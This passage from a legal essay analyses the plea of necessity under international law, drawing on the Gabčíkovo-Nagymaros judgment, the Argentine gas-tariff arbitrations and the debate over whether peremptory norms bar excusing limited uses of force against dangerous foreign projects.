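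Hungary's own evidence supports a more serious criticism of that omission. The Academy's committee had reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. If a state can prove a danger only by letting the project run, it can never prove the danger in time to prevent it. The Court answered that Hungary had other means of controlling the water, which was reasonable because Hungary held the sluices at Dunakiliti. That answer would not work for a project whose first failure could not be undone.

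Later events on the Danube only partly test Hungary's predictions, because the system was not built as planned. The Nagymaros dam was never built, and Gabčíkovo runs more or less continuously instead of in peak mode. Nagy reports that the river has become much cleaner since socialist heavy industry collapsed and European Union rules arrived, so the threat to the groundwater has receded. But he also quotes a 2017 study by Mária Petrášová-Šibíková and colleagues, which found that all three of the floodplain forest sites it examined had changed for the worse over 23 years. Some of the harm Hungary feared did occur, though less than it had predicted.

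Hungary would probably have lost even if the Court had applied a precautionary standard of proof. It would still have had other means of protecting the river and Budapest's water, and the Court would still have held that Hungary had contributed to the situation.

Harrington (2022), in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Judgment after a Quarter Century*, judges the decision more favourably. She credits the Court with accepting that environmental harm can support a plea of necessity, and says this helped make environmental law part of international law. She also credits Judge Weeramantry, the Court's vice-president, who argued in a separate opinion that states must keep assessing the environmental effects of a large project as long as it operates. Her claim that the judgment shows how a state can successfully plead necessity over the environment goes too far, since Hungary lost, but before 1997 it was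 doubtful whether such a plea could meet the first condition.

Later cases have filled part of the gap Nagy complains about, although they did not change the plea of necessity. In Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010), the ICJ held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it extended this duty beyond industrial activities. If the assessment confirms a risk of significant harm, the state planning the work must also notify and consult the neighbour where this is needed to decide on preventive measures.

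Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from assessing a road it built along the border. The Court found no emergency, so it did not decide whether a real one would have excused Costa Rica.

These rulings put the burden of investigating on the state that runs the project, which is close to what Hungary wanted. A host state that skipped the assessment would be in breach, and the neighbour could respond with countermeasures. The neighbour might also argue that the missing assessment affects what evidence was "reasonably available" to it. Neither ruling lowers the standard of proof for a plea of necessity. Courts have been slower to accept precaution. Nagy notes that a tribunal in the Indus waters dispute between India and Pakistan discussed the precautionary approach in 2013 but did not apply it.

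### Was the plea customary law?

Sloane criticizes the Court and the ILC for relying on each other. He also argues that the Court announced a different rule from the one states had followed until then.

In his account, the older law recognised a single ground for the plea, a threat to the existence of the state. In 1832 Portugal seized British property to supply troops fighting an insurgency, although a treaty protected the property. The British government's legal adviser thought Portugal could depart from the treaty because its "very existence" might be at stake.

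Tribunals applied the same standard to debt. The Ottoman Empire blamed its late payments to Russia on a financial crisis. In 1912 a tribunal found that paying about six million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence.

Sloane finds that no state clearly pleaded necessity in the environmental incidents. Russia's foreign minister compared his measures against seal hunters to force majeure and self-defence. Canada did not think its seizure of the *Estai* was a breach that needed an excuse.

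Sloane therefore regards Article 25 as partly, and perhaps substantially, an innovation. It replaced the survival of the state with the broader "essential interest" and added a weighing of one state's interests against another's, which he finds in none of the early cases. As far as he could discover, no international tribunal had upheld a plea of necessity on its merits before the twenty-first century. Under the older rule, Hungary's plea would have failed at the first condition, because a drying floodplain does not threaten the existence of a state.

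This is largely persuasive as history. Only seven years before the judgment, an arbitral tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France had called the ILC's proposal "controversial". Sloane also does not think the plea could rest on a general principle common to national legal systems, as the lawyer Bin Cheng proposed in 1953. Some legal systems treat necessity as a justification, which makes the act rightful, and others as an excuse, which only spares the person who did it from blame.

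Sarah Heathcote takes a different view of the precedents. Sloane records that she considers Article 25 a codification of custom, apart from its reference to the interests of the international community as a whole. The Court did not examine state practice because Hungary and Slovakia both accepted the ILC's draft as the test, so the judges had no dispute about its wording to resolve. This excuses the Court but does not strengthen its statement about custom, since the agreement of two governments is weak evidence of what the others believed.

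The better reply is that customary law can change after a court has described it. Courts and tribunals have kept treating the plea as custom, as the ICJ did in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank. Sloane notes a "striking growth" in necessity pleas over the preceding decades, in fields from trade to the seizure of ships. A rule can become custom if states plead it and courts apply it for long enough without serious objection from other governments.

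A government that pleaded necessity today could therefore expect a court to accept Article 25 as the law and concentrate on the facts. The disagreement matters least for the gravest dangers, because a threat to a state's existence would also have met the older standard. On Sloane's account, the older rule was even more generous to such a state, because it applied however much the other side would lose.

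### Hungary stopped its own works

The case has an important limit as a guide to action against dangerous foreign projects. Hungary broke a promise to build, and both the Nagymaros and Dunakiliti dams were on its own territory. It sent nobody into Czechoslovakia and damaged nothing there. A state that shut down a plant in another country would have to justify the harm to the host state's essential interests. The Court did not examine that condition, so the judgment does not help with what may be the hardest part of such a case.

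Some of the differences would favour the acting state. A neighbour with no part in a project would not have contributed to the danger by agreeing to it. It would also have no sluices of its own to manage the danger, and no treaty clause allowing it to take more water. Hungary lost partly because it had so many lawful ways to influence the project, and a state outside the project would usually have fewer.

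Variant C, which Czechoslovakia built entirely on its own territory, was the closest thing in the case to a dangerous foreign project. Hungary considered it about as harmful as the original plan. Hungary protested, proposed joint studies and, on the day Czechoslovakia began to close the river, applied to the ICJ, though it later acknowledged that the Court had no jurisdiction without Czechoslovakia's agreement. It did not try to stop the construction by force or sabotage.

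Hungary's main legal response was to declare the treaty terminated, partly on the ground of necessity. The Court held that necessity cannot end a treaty, because it only suspends the duty to comply.

The Court also held that Czechoslovakia did nothing wrong while it was only building Variant C, because it could still have abandoned the works. It broke the treaty when it dammed the Danube in October 1992. A host state may therefore commit no breach until its project starts to operate, unless it has neglected a separate duty, such as the impact assessment that the Court has required since 2010. Until there is a breach, its neighbours cannot take countermeasures. They can negotiate or plead necessity, but to plead necessity they must prove the project's effects before it operates, which Hungary could not do.

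## Argentina's financial crisis: what "the only way" and "contribution" mean

In January 2002, during an economic collapse, Argentina abolished the dollar-based tariffs it had promised to investors in its gas industry. American companies claimed compensation under an investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity. Arbitrators heard much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagreed about whether Argentina's measures were the only way to avert the peril and whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis. Hungary's plea had failed on both points, but the International Court of Justice dealt with them in a few paragraphs. The Argentine rulings are the fullest treatment of these two conditions, and these conditions are the most likely to defeat a plea about a dangerous foreign project.

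### The crisis and the claims

Argentina privatised its gas industry in the early 1990s and offered guarantees to attract foreign money. Gas companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars, convert them into pesos for billing and adjust them twice a year for American inflation. In 2000 Argentina suspended the inflation adjustment.

The worst of the crisis came in December 2001. One of the companies, LG&E, brought its claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes. The arbitrators found that almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed and that a quarter of the population could not afford enough food. On 1 December the government limited withdrawals from bank accounts to 1,000 pesos a month. Tens of people died in the riots that followed, and the president resigned. The Emergency Law of 6 January 2002, which officials drafted in six days, ended the calculation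 of tariffs in dollars, and the government then froze them in pesos.

Each claim went to a separate tribunal of three arbitrators, and no tribunal had to follow another. ICSID has no appeal court. The losing side can ask a committee to annul an award only on narrow grounds, such as that the arbitrators manifestly exceeded their powers or failed to give reasons, and a mistake about the law is not enough.

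| Case | Ruling on the plea | Damages | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Rejected, May 2005 | $133.2 million | A committee annulled one finding, on another subject, in 2007 |
| LG&E | Accepted for about 17 months, October 2006 | $57.4 million, for losses outside those months | Not annulled |
| Enron | Rejected, May 2007 | Over $106 million | A committee annulled the ruling on necessity and the damages in July 2010 |
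| Sempra | Rejected, September 2007 | Over $128 million | A committee annulled the whole award in June 2010 |

The damages for CMS come from IISD, a sustainable-development institute, and those for Enron and Sempra from Mondaq, a legal publisher.

The three rejections carry less weight than three independent ones would. Two of the arbitrators in Sempra had also sat in CMS, and according to Mondaq, several pages on necessity in the Enron and Sempra awards are nearly word-for-word the same.

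### Two readings of the same facts

Argentina argued in every case that the crisis had threatened the existence of the state. Within a few days at the end of 2001, the country had five presidents. The LG&E tribunal saw this as part of a breakdown that threatened the "total collapse" of the state. The ICSID tribunal in Sempra thought it showed the opposite, because the succession had been orderly and constitutional. It accepted that the crisis was severe but saw no convincing evidence that events were out of control.

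The tribunals also disagreed about the alternatives. In Sempra the arbitrators said that there are always many ways to deal with an economic crisis, so it was hard to believe that Argentina had only one. They declined to say which alternative it should have chosen. Faced with a similar argument, the LG&E tribunal replied that a state may have several responses available. It accepted that Argentina could have designed its recovery plan differently, but found that the country needed some economy-wide plan and that any such plan had to deal with the tariffs.

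Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly each tribunal described Argentina's actions. An economy-wide recovery plan may well have been the only way out of the crisis, but abolishing dollar tariffs for gas companies was only one possible part of such a plan. Almost any act can pass or fail the test depending on how broadly a court describes it. In the cracked chemical tank example, draining the tank may be the only way to save the city, but sending the acting state's own engineers to drain it on a particular night may not be.

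### The treaty's own emergency clause

The investment treaty between the United States and Argentina contained an emergency clause, Article XI. Under it, the treaty did not prevent either state from taking measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for the protection of its essential security interests.

Argentina argued that each state could judge for itself, in good faith, when the clause applied. All four tribunals rejected this. In CMS, the ICSID arbitrators pointed out that when states want this power, they say so in the treaty, as in a trade agreement that covers action a state "considers necessary".

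The tribunals then disagreed over how the clause related to Article 25. The LG&E tribunal applied Article XI first and excused Argentina under it, adding that its analysis of Article 25 supported this result but would not have established the defence alone. The Sempra tribunal called Article XI "inseparable" from the customary plea because the treaty did not define an essential security interest. It therefore required Argentina to meet every condition of Article 25 to benefit from the clause.

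Argentina had good grounds to object to this second approach. Article 25 matters only after a breach, and if Article XI applies, the state has not broken the treaty. Article XI also does not mention "the only way" or the state's own contribution. It is closer to the 1969 convention on oil pollution, which turned an excuse into a limited right.

The annulment committees also disagreed about this. The CMS committee thought the tribunal had made a manifest error of law by failing to separate the two rules, but left its ruling on necessity in place. *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* (Peterson, 2010) reports that the Sempra committee annulled the award because the arbitrators had failed to apply Article XI. A month later, the Enron committee found that a similar reading of the clause was not grounds for annulment. It annulled that part of the award only because it depended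 on a faulty ruling under Article 25.

LG&E is therefore a weaker precedent for the plea of necessity than it looks. A state that acts against a dangerous project abroad will rarely have a treaty clause like Article XI to rely on, so it will have to satisfy Article 25. The tribunal in Urbaser v. Argentina (2016) later accepted Argentina's plea, but it refused damages mainly because the investors were to blame for the failure of their investment.

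### What "the only way" could mean

In Enron, the economist Sebastián Edwards testified for the investors that Argentina had other options, and Nouriel Roubini, testifying for Argentina, disagreed. The tribunal preferred Edwards's opinion and concluded that Argentina's measures were not the only way. The ICSID committee that reviewed the award in 2010 objected that the tribunal had applied an economist's opinion instead of a legal test. An economist can assess whether other policies existed, but the tribunal also had to decide, as a matter of law, whether those policies counted as alternatives under Article 25, and it had not explained how it did so.

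The committee said the arbitrators should have considered what "the only way" means. It could be meant literally, so that the plea fails if the state could have done anything else at all, though the committee noted that few if any economic crises would then qualify. It could also mean that the state had no alternative that would have avoided a breach or involved a less serious one.

This second reading is more sensible. Suppose the acting state could send its engineers to the cracked tank by road or by helicopter, and both would violate the host state's sovereignty equally. On a literal reading, neither is the only way, because the other exists. The test should be whether the state could have protected the city lawfully or with a smaller breach.

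The committee also asked how to treat an alternative that is lawful but less likely to work. In its example, an unlawful measure has a 90 per cent chance of being 90 per cent effective, and a lawful one has a 50 per cent chance of being 60 per cent effective. If a failed measure achieves nothing, the unlawful one can be expected to avert 81 per cent of the harm and the lawful one 30 per cent. The committee did not say whether a state that chose the unlawful measure could still plead necessity.

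The ILC's rule that a lawful alternative counts even if it is more expensive or less convenient does not settle whether an alternative that would probably fail also counts. In the Danube case, the ICJ relied on alternatives that it believed would work, such as treating river water. It did not require Hungary to risk Budapest's water supply on a remedy that would probably fail.

But a state cannot be free to choose whatever works best, because acting alone is nearly always quicker and surer than asking permission. A reasonable rule would be that a lawful alternative defeats the plea if it offers adequate protection, even if the breach offers more. The time available also matters. If the tank will hold for a week, the acting state can spend two days asking the host state to drain it and still have time to send engineers. Britain similarly let the salvage company try to refloat the *Torrey Canyon*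 before bombing the ship.

The committee also asked who judges the alternatives, and on what information. A tribunal might use everything known by the time of its award, or it might ask what a reasonable and qualified decision-maker would have concluded when the state acted. It might also allow the state a "margin of appreciation", accepting the state's view so long as it was reasonable, even if other reasonable people would have disagreed.

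Hindsight is the least plausible of these. The ILC judges the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time, and it would be odd to judge the ways of averting it differently. Whether courts should defer to the state is less clear. In the Danube case the ICJ decided for itself what Hungary could have done. The decision does not rule out a margin of appreciation, but states have little reason to count on one after it.

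The Enron decision is more useful for the questions the committee asked than as a precedent. The committee annulled the ruling partly because the arbitrators had not dealt with those questions, though it admitted that neither side seemed to have raised them before the tribunal. Elsewhere in the decision, it repeatedly refused to consider whether the arbitrators had got the law wrong. It did not answer the questions itself because that was not its role.

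### The wall in the occupied Palestinian territory

The ICJ had applied the same condition in July 2004, in an advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had argued only that the Court should not give an opinion. The Court considered the plea on its own initiative, as Sloane notes tribunals sometimes do.

The Court was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel against the attacks it faced. It did not list the alternatives, but an obvious one was a wall on Israel's own territory. The Court described the act narrowly, as the Sempra tribunal later did, by looking at the chosen route rather than at a security barrier in general. Its doubt was enough to defeat the plea, so it did not have to prove that another route would have worked.

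An advisory opinion does not bind states, and the reasoning on this point is very short. But the opinion suggests that a government would have to defend the details of an operation as well as the decision to act.

### How large a contribution defeats the plea

The Enron and Sempra tribunals found that both Argentina's policies and outside shocks had caused the crisis. They concluded that the state had "to an extent", or "to some extent", contributed substantially, which leaves the size of its contribution unclear. The problem had built up over a decade under several governments, but the tribunals held that the state had to answer for all of them.

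The LG&E tribunal saw no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, because the investors had not proved it and the government had tried to limit the crisis. Neither reason is strong. A state normally has to prove a defence it relies on, although arguably the other side should prove an exception such as contribution. A government may also try to end a crisis that it helped to cause. In the Sempra case, even Argentina's own expert, Roubini, accepted that budget deficits and debt had played a part.

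The Enron committee also asked what "contribution" means. Read literally, the condition would defeat the plea whenever the state helped cause the crisis, however small, blameless or unforeseeable its part. The tribunal seemed to require fault, since it said the rule stops a state from profiting from its own fault. But it did not say whether the fault had to be deliberate, reckless or merely negligent. The economist Edwards had called Argentina's policies "misguided", but the committee held that this criticism did not by itself amount to a contribution in law.

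The requirement in the ILC's commentary that the contribution be substantial resolves part of this, but a state can contribute substantially without being at fault. Suppose a factory owned by the acting state sold the chemical plant its tanks, and nobody could have known that the steel was defective. The acting state would lose the plea if causation is enough, but keep it if fault is required.

Requiring fault fits the purpose the tribunals gave for the rule. It also avoids punishing a state for every policy that turned out badly, which matters because a government that shares a river, a market or a technology with its neighbour will often have had some part in the danger. But judges would have to decide how careful a government should have been, sometimes over many years. The ICJ may be stricter, judging by Hungary's case, where the state's contribution was largely agreeing to the dams and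 then hurrying the work.

### Who pays when the plea succeeds

Tribunals have also disagreed about whether a state whose plea succeeds must compensate for material loss under Article 27.

The CMS tribunal said that Argentina would have had to compensate the investors even if its plea had succeeded, because otherwise they would bear the whole cost of protecting Argentina's interests. If the two sides could not agree on a sum, the tribunal would set it. The annulment committee disagreed, reading Article 27 as only leaving the question of compensation open.

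The LG&E tribunal made the investors bear their losses during the state of necessity, which it held had lasted from 1 December 2001 until 26 April 2003, although Argentina kept extending its emergency law after that. From 27 April 2003, Argentina had to restore the tariffs or compensate the investors. In its 2007 award on damages, ICSID's *LG&E Energy Corp. v. Argentine Republic*, the tribunal put the investors' lost dividends at $79.7 million and deducted $28.8 million for the period of necessity.

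The tribunal justified this by saying that Article XI exempted Argentina from liability. That is a fair reading, because a state that acts within the clause does not breach the treaty. The reasoning does not apply to a state that relies on Article 25 alone, because the question then is whether the state should pay even though it is not responsible for a wrong.

In *EDF International S.A. v. Argentine Republic* (2016), another ICSID claim arising from the crisis, the committee upheld a ruling that reached the opposite conclusion. The tribunal had made the plea conditional on restoring the investors' earlier position or compensating them. The committee thought this condition followed from the temporary nature of necessity. But the rule that an obligation revives when the peril ends does not determine who bears the losses incurred before then.

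State practice also leaves open whether compensation is due. Only a little over a dozen governments have expressed a view. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom accepted that compensation could be due, while France and Chile rejected the idea. Hungary offered to pay for its breach, but Argentina and Zimbabwe denied owing anything when investors sued them. Customary law therefore probably does not yet require compensation in every case.

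There is still a strong practical case for offering compensation. If the acting state drains the tank and ruins the chemicals inside, paying the company costs very little compared with the lives of a city's inhabitants. An offer would also help the state argue that it had taken others' interests seriously. In the Danube case, however, Slovakia accepted that compensation was fair but warned that a state might treat payment as a way of buying itself out of its obligations.

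## The bar on excusing force: peremptory norms from 1980 to 2022

Hungary pleaded necessity for stopping work on its own dams, and Argentina for breaking its promises about gas tariffs. Neither had used force, so the judges and arbitrators could go straight to the conditions of Article 25. A state that bombed a dangerous plant abroad, or sent soldiers to seize it, would first have to show that its plea was not barred by Article 26, under which no defence can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Lawyers agree that Article 26 rules out excusing aggression but disagree about whether it also rules out excusing a small, carefully aimed use of force, and the ILC's texts support both sides.

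### Germany's plea in 1914

On 2 August 1914 the German minister in Brussels delivered a note demanding free passage through Belgium for the German army. Germany claimed it had to forestall a French advance along the same route, and promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage. Prussia and other powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty in 1839.

Belgium refused, and German troops invaded on 4 August. That day Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament that "we are in a state of self-defence and necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion broke international law and promised to repair the wrong once Germany had reached its military goals.

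Germany's plea, the ILC's classic example of abuse, would easily fail the conditions of Article 25. Germany feared a French advance through Belgium but did not establish that one was coming, and the invasion took away the independence of a country that threatened nobody. But the conditions are a weak safeguard when only the government that wants to act decides whether they are met, as in August 1914. A flat ban leaves that government less to judge in its own favour.

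The ILC had this history in mind when it first drafted the bar. In 1980 it explained that fears about the plea often came from past attempts to justify "aggression, conquest and forcible annexation" (quoted in Kajtár 2021, *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations*). Manton thinks the plea's reputation for abuse is undeserved. Even if he is right, the invasion of Belgium was serious enough to explain why governments wanted a firm rule.

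The *Caroline* incident of 1837 also took place before states had agreed to any general ban on force, so there was no ban for self-defence to be an exception to. The ILC therefore reads the incident as an early case of necessity rather than self-defence. The United States had not attacked Britain, and the ship belonged to private American citizens. Britain had to excuse entering the territory of a country with which it was at peace. A lawyer whom the British government consulted called the raid "absolutely necessary as a measure of precaution". The two governments closed the dispute in 1842 by agreeing that "a strong overpowering necessity" could suspend the respect owed to another state's territory. Such a plea depends on the danger, whoever caused it. The ILC's reading does not make the raid a precedent for using force now, because a state that did the same today would have to answer for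 it under Article 2(4).

### Ago's distinction and draft Article 33

The ILC first drafted an article on necessity in 1980, working from a report by Roberto Ago, who had led its work on state responsibility. Ago had no doubt that the prohibition of aggression was peremptory. But he distinguished some limited incursions whose aims, in his view, had nothing in common with aggression, such as crossing a border to pursue an armed band, rescue people in danger, or remove a source of trouble that threatened to spread. He left open whether necessity could excuse such acts.

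The last of these examples fits the cracked chemical tank. If Ago's distinction is good law, a neighbour might still be able to plead necessity for using a little force to drain the tank, but could not plead it for occupying the province around it.

The ILC put the bar in the article on necessity, draft Article 33, and included a similar clause in the article on consent. A state could not plead necessity if the obligation it had broken arose out of a peremptory norm, or if a treaty excluded the plea "explicitly or implicitly". The second exclusion later became Article 25(2)(a).

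The commentary on the draft is ambiguous about force short of aggression. It gives aggression as the example of a peremptory prohibition. But in a passage that Kajtár quotes, the ILC said the duty not to commit "any forcible violation" of another state's territory or political independence was "beyond doubt" peremptory. On that wording, even a brief armed raid on the plant could not be excused. Kajtár adds that the ILC's commentary on self-defence also treated the general prohibition of force as peremptory.

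The ILC never resolved this. James Crawford, who took over the work in the 1990s, explained in 1999 that the answer depended on whether the UN Charter left any room for the plea. He did not think it was the ILC's job to give an authoritative interpretation of the Charter's rules on force.

### Article 26 and humanitarian intervention

In 2001 the ILC moved the bar from the article on necessity to a separate one, Article 26, which covers all six defences. The ILC reasoned that a single article was more economical and better suited norms that override all others. To illustrate the wider bar, it noted that one genocide cannot justify another as a countermeasure.

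Under Article 26, no defence can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. According to the ILC, the article applies only once there has been a breach, so states can still defend themselves or invite foreign troops in. A state that fights within its right of self-defence does not break the prohibition of force, and neither does a state whose soldiers enter a country at its government's invitation. A state that pleads necessity, however, admits the breach and asks to be excused, so the bar affects necessity far more than self-defence or consent.

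While the ILC was finishing the Articles, the Netherlands asked it to add humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities abroad, as a further defence. Crawford replied that this part of the Articles did not deal with the rules on force, but that cases "not otherwise provided for" could be dealt with under the criteria for necessity. The lawyers Andreas Laursen and Ian Johnstone took this to mean that the plea might cover such an intervention.

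Kajtár considers the reply evasive and relies on a clearer argument that Crawford made in 1999. If states accept humanitarian intervention as lawful, there is no breach to excuse, and if they do not, it is an unlawful use of force like any other. The ILC took much the same position in its final commentary, where it wrote that Article 25 does not cover whether forcible humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's authority is lawful. In the ILC's view, considerations like those behind the plea may matter, but only in interpreting the rules on force.

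Crawford's argument applies equally to an attack on a dangerous project. The acting state would have to show that the prohibition of force itself contains an exception for preventing catastrophes, which would require evidence that other governments accept one. Meeting the conditions of Article 25 would neither provide that evidence nor substitute for the exception.

### The 2022 conclusions

The International Law Commission returned to the subject in a project led by the South African lawyer Dire Tladi. The Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) restates the bar in Conclusion 18, again for every defence. An annex lists eight peremptory norms, beginning with the prohibition of aggression, but does not include the wider prohibition of force.

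This omission proves little, because the ILC described the list as non-exhaustive and as a collection of norms it had already called peremptory in earlier work. It also wrote that the conclusions do not try to settle the content of individual norms. Johnston (2021) objects that the ILC has repeatedly declared norms peremptory without giving detailed reasons.

The conclusions matter more for the consequences of a breach. Ordinarily, if the acting state sent engineers to the chemical plant without permission, only the host state would be entitled to complain. But under Conclusion 17, every state may invoke responsibility for the breach of a peremptory norm. Under Conclusion 19, states must cooperate to end a serious breach and must not recognise its results as lawful. A breach is serious if it is "gross or systematic", so a single small strike might not qualify.

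States also cannot avoid a peremptory norm by agreement among themselves. Conclusion 10 makes a treaty void if it conflicted with such a norm when the parties concluded it. A pact among some governments to attack dangerous plants in other countries would therefore have no legal force, however good their reasons.

### Whether the norm covers all force or only aggression

| Year | ILC text | What it called peremptory |
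|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Commentary on the draft law of treaties | "the law of the Charter concerning the prohibition of the use of force" |
| 1980 | Commentary on draft Article 33 | Aggression, and also any forcible violation of another state's territory or independence |
| 2001 | Commentary on Article 26 | Aggression |
| 2022 | Annex to the conclusions | Aggression |

Most lawyers think the whole prohibition of force is peremptory, and on that view the plea can never excuse a strike. The ILC's recent wording seems to favour the narrower view that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory. But Kajtár found that both authorities the ILC cited in 2001 to show that the prohibition of aggression is peremptory support the same conclusion about the wider prohibition. These were governments' declarations at the conference that adopted the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and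 the ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over US support for armed rebels.

In that judgment the ICJ quoted the ILC's sentence from 1966, and Kajtár reads this as a ruling that Article 2(4) is peremptory. Green, in *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, thinks this is the better reading but accepts that the passage is ambiguous, because the Court used the quotation to show that the prohibition was customary law. He also points out that the ILC gave no evidence for the sentence in 1966, the Court then relied on it, and in 2001 the ILC cited both its own earlier statement and the Court. Sloane makes the same complaint about the customary status of necessity.

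Under the Vienna Convention, a norm is peremptory if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no derogation from it is permitted, meaning that no treaty or other rule can release a state from it. *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (Tladi, 2018) records that many governments wanted this standard to mean acceptance by "a very large majority" of states. Romania thought that in practice this came close to unanimity.

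Green doubts that the prohibition of force has been shown to meet this standard. He found that only ten of the 103 delegations at the 1968 Vienna conference explicitly called it peremptory. In debates on a UN declaration in 1970, Argentina, Iraq and Ethiopia did so, while Hungary, India and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) took the opposite view. In 1987, when governments debated another declaration on the use of force, only Greece raised the point. Green concludes that lawyers have too easily assumed the norm is peremptory, not that it lacks this status.

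Johnston relies on Olivier Corten, a Belgian lawyer who reads much of the same record more favourably. Corten found that numerous states called the prohibition peremptory and many more implied it in general language. He also found that these states meant the prohibition of force and not only of aggression. The disagreement is partly about how to count governments that did not use the exact words. Green's low numbers are a reason to doubt that the wider norm is peremptory, but they do not show that governments preferred a narrower one. Very few governments ever said that aggression was peremptory and lesser force was not.

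Green's second objection is that a peremptory norm allows no derogation, yet states may use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. If the prohibition on force, without its exceptions, were peremptory, he argues, the North Atlantic Treaty would be void, because it commits NATO's members to defend one another. Writing every exception into the norm would make it long, and also unclear, because states still argue about when self-defence begins.

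Johnston's solution is to define the peremptory norm as the customary prohibition of force minus every case in which states accept a legally valid reason for using it. This excludes self-defence, force authorised under the Charter and force to which the host state consents. The remaining prohibition is peremptory, whether the force is large or small. The norm does not have to spell out the details of self-defence, because it covers whatever force the law of self-defence does not allow at the time.

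This is a good answer to Green's second objection, and it shows what a supporter of the narrower view would have to prove. Johnston's method would also subtract small uses of force justified by necessity, but only if states accepted that justification as established custom. According to Kajtár, states have relied on the plea to justify force only twice since 1945. Belgium did so both times, over its intervention in the Congo in 1960 and in the Kosovo case of 1999. Two claims by one government fall far short of custom, and the ILC notes that the Security Council debated the Congo intervention without discussing the plea as such.

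### The case for small, targeted force

A few lawyers nonetheless defend the narrower view, and Kajtár names four of them. John-Alex Romano argues from the danger of armed groups with weapons of mass destruction, and Johnstone argues from humanitarian intervention. Laursen is concerned with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Maria Agius is concerned with limited operations to rescue a state's citizens abroad. Romano, Johnstone and Agius all rely on the ambiguity in the ILC's 1980 work.

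Laursen is a less certain supporter than the others. Kajtár presents him as denying that the general prohibition on force is peremptory, but Green quotes the same article, in which Laursen wrote that all use of force probably does fall under a peremptory norm, "although this is not entirely clear".

The view is most persuasive when it starts from the purpose of the bar, which the ILC intended to stop governments from justifying conquest as necessity. A team that crosses the border at night, overpowers two guards, drains the tank and leaves before morning is not attempting conquest. Article 25 would still require the state to prove the peril, show that it had no other way to avert it and weigh the host state's interests. An absolute bar would require a government to let a city die rather than overpower two guards, and governments may stop taking such a law seriously.

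The host state cannot know the purpose of the raid while it is happening. It sees foreign soldiers attacking an industrial site and may reasonably respond as if a larger attack were beginning. Kajtár argues that Article 2(4) exists to prevent even the slightest violence between states. Excusing well-meant raids would also encourage governments to describe other raids as well-meant, as Germany did in 1914.

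He also argues that excusing force does not fit the temporary nature of the plea. A state that stops paying a debt in an emergency can resume payment later, so necessity only suspends the obligation. But once a state has carried out a strike, it has nothing left to resume, and excusing the strike would release it from the prohibition altogether. This argument is less convincing than his others, because some breaches that necessity might excuse, such as destroying a ship, are also final.

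The ICJ has considered one case of the kind of limited operation that supporters of the narrower view have in mind. In November 1946, three weeks after mines had badly damaged two of its destroyers in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept Albanian waters without Albania's consent. Britain argued that it needed to secure the mines as evidence and that it had threatened neither Albania's territory nor its independence. In 1949 the Court rejected these arguments and described the right of intervention that Britain claimed as "the manifestation of a policy of force".

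The judgment does not settle the dispute, because the Court did not discuss the plea of necessity or peremptory norms. The Court also imposed no penalty beyond declaring that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. But the judgment shows that a limited and fairly reasonable aim did not make an armed entry lawful.

Agius draws the opposite lesson from the ICJ's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall. The Court considered the merits of the necessity plea, which suggests to her that the rules on force do not exclude it. Kajtár replies that the Court could do so because building the wall was not a use of force. The opinion therefore gives little support to a state that wants to excuse a strike.

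### What counts as aggression under Resolution 3314

Even if only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory, necessity can excuse fewer uses of force than it might seem. The UN General Assembly defined aggression in Resolution 3314 of 1974, mainly to guide the Security Council. Article 3 lists acts that qualify, whether or not anyone has declared war. They include bombardment of another state's territory, "the use of any weapons" against it, an attack on it by armed forces, and any resulting military occupation, "however temporary". Article 5 adds that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression.

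In the chemical plant example, firing a missile at the control room would be a bombardment. Sending soldiers to storm the plant and hold it overnight would be an attack followed by a temporary occupation. Both acts are on the list, so both could be aggression even if the acting state wanted only to save its own people. Unarmed engineers who slipped across the border would violate the host state's sovereignty without using force, so the bar would not apply to them on either view.

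The two views therefore differ mainly over cases in between, such as engineers with an armed escort that never fires a shot. An attack on a single merchant ship at sea is another such case. Article 3 mentions only attacks on a state's armed forces or its "marine and air fleets", so the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* would probably have fallen outside its list. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the Security Council can add to it.

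Supporters of the narrower view can cite Article 2 of the resolution in reply. It presumes that the first state to use armed force in breach of the Charter is the aggressor, but lets the Security Council decide otherwise, for instance because the acts or their consequences are "not of sufficient gravity". A single missile that destroyed an empty control room might fall below that threshold. The statute of the International Criminal Court also supports their view. Its 2010 amendment on aggression copies the list from Resolution 3314 but makes individuals criminally liable only for a "manifest" violation of the Charter, judged by its character, gravity and scale.

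This reply keeps the narrower view consistent, but the acting state would then have to argue both that its strike was too minor to be aggression and that it was the only way to avert a catastrophe. Both claims can be true if the target is small and isolated. They become hard to combine if the project is large or well defended, or if people are working inside.

### Whether the Charter itself excludes the plea

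Even where no peremptory norm is involved, Article 25(2)(a) rules out the plea if the breached obligation itself excludes it, even implicitly, as the law of armed conflict does.

Kajtár argues that the Charter's rules on force are of this kind. States wrote them for emergencies and provided two exceptions, self-defence under Article 51 and Security Council authorisation. A third exception, based on one state's assessment of its own peril, would defeat the purpose of having only two. Article 103, under which Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties, strengthens his case.

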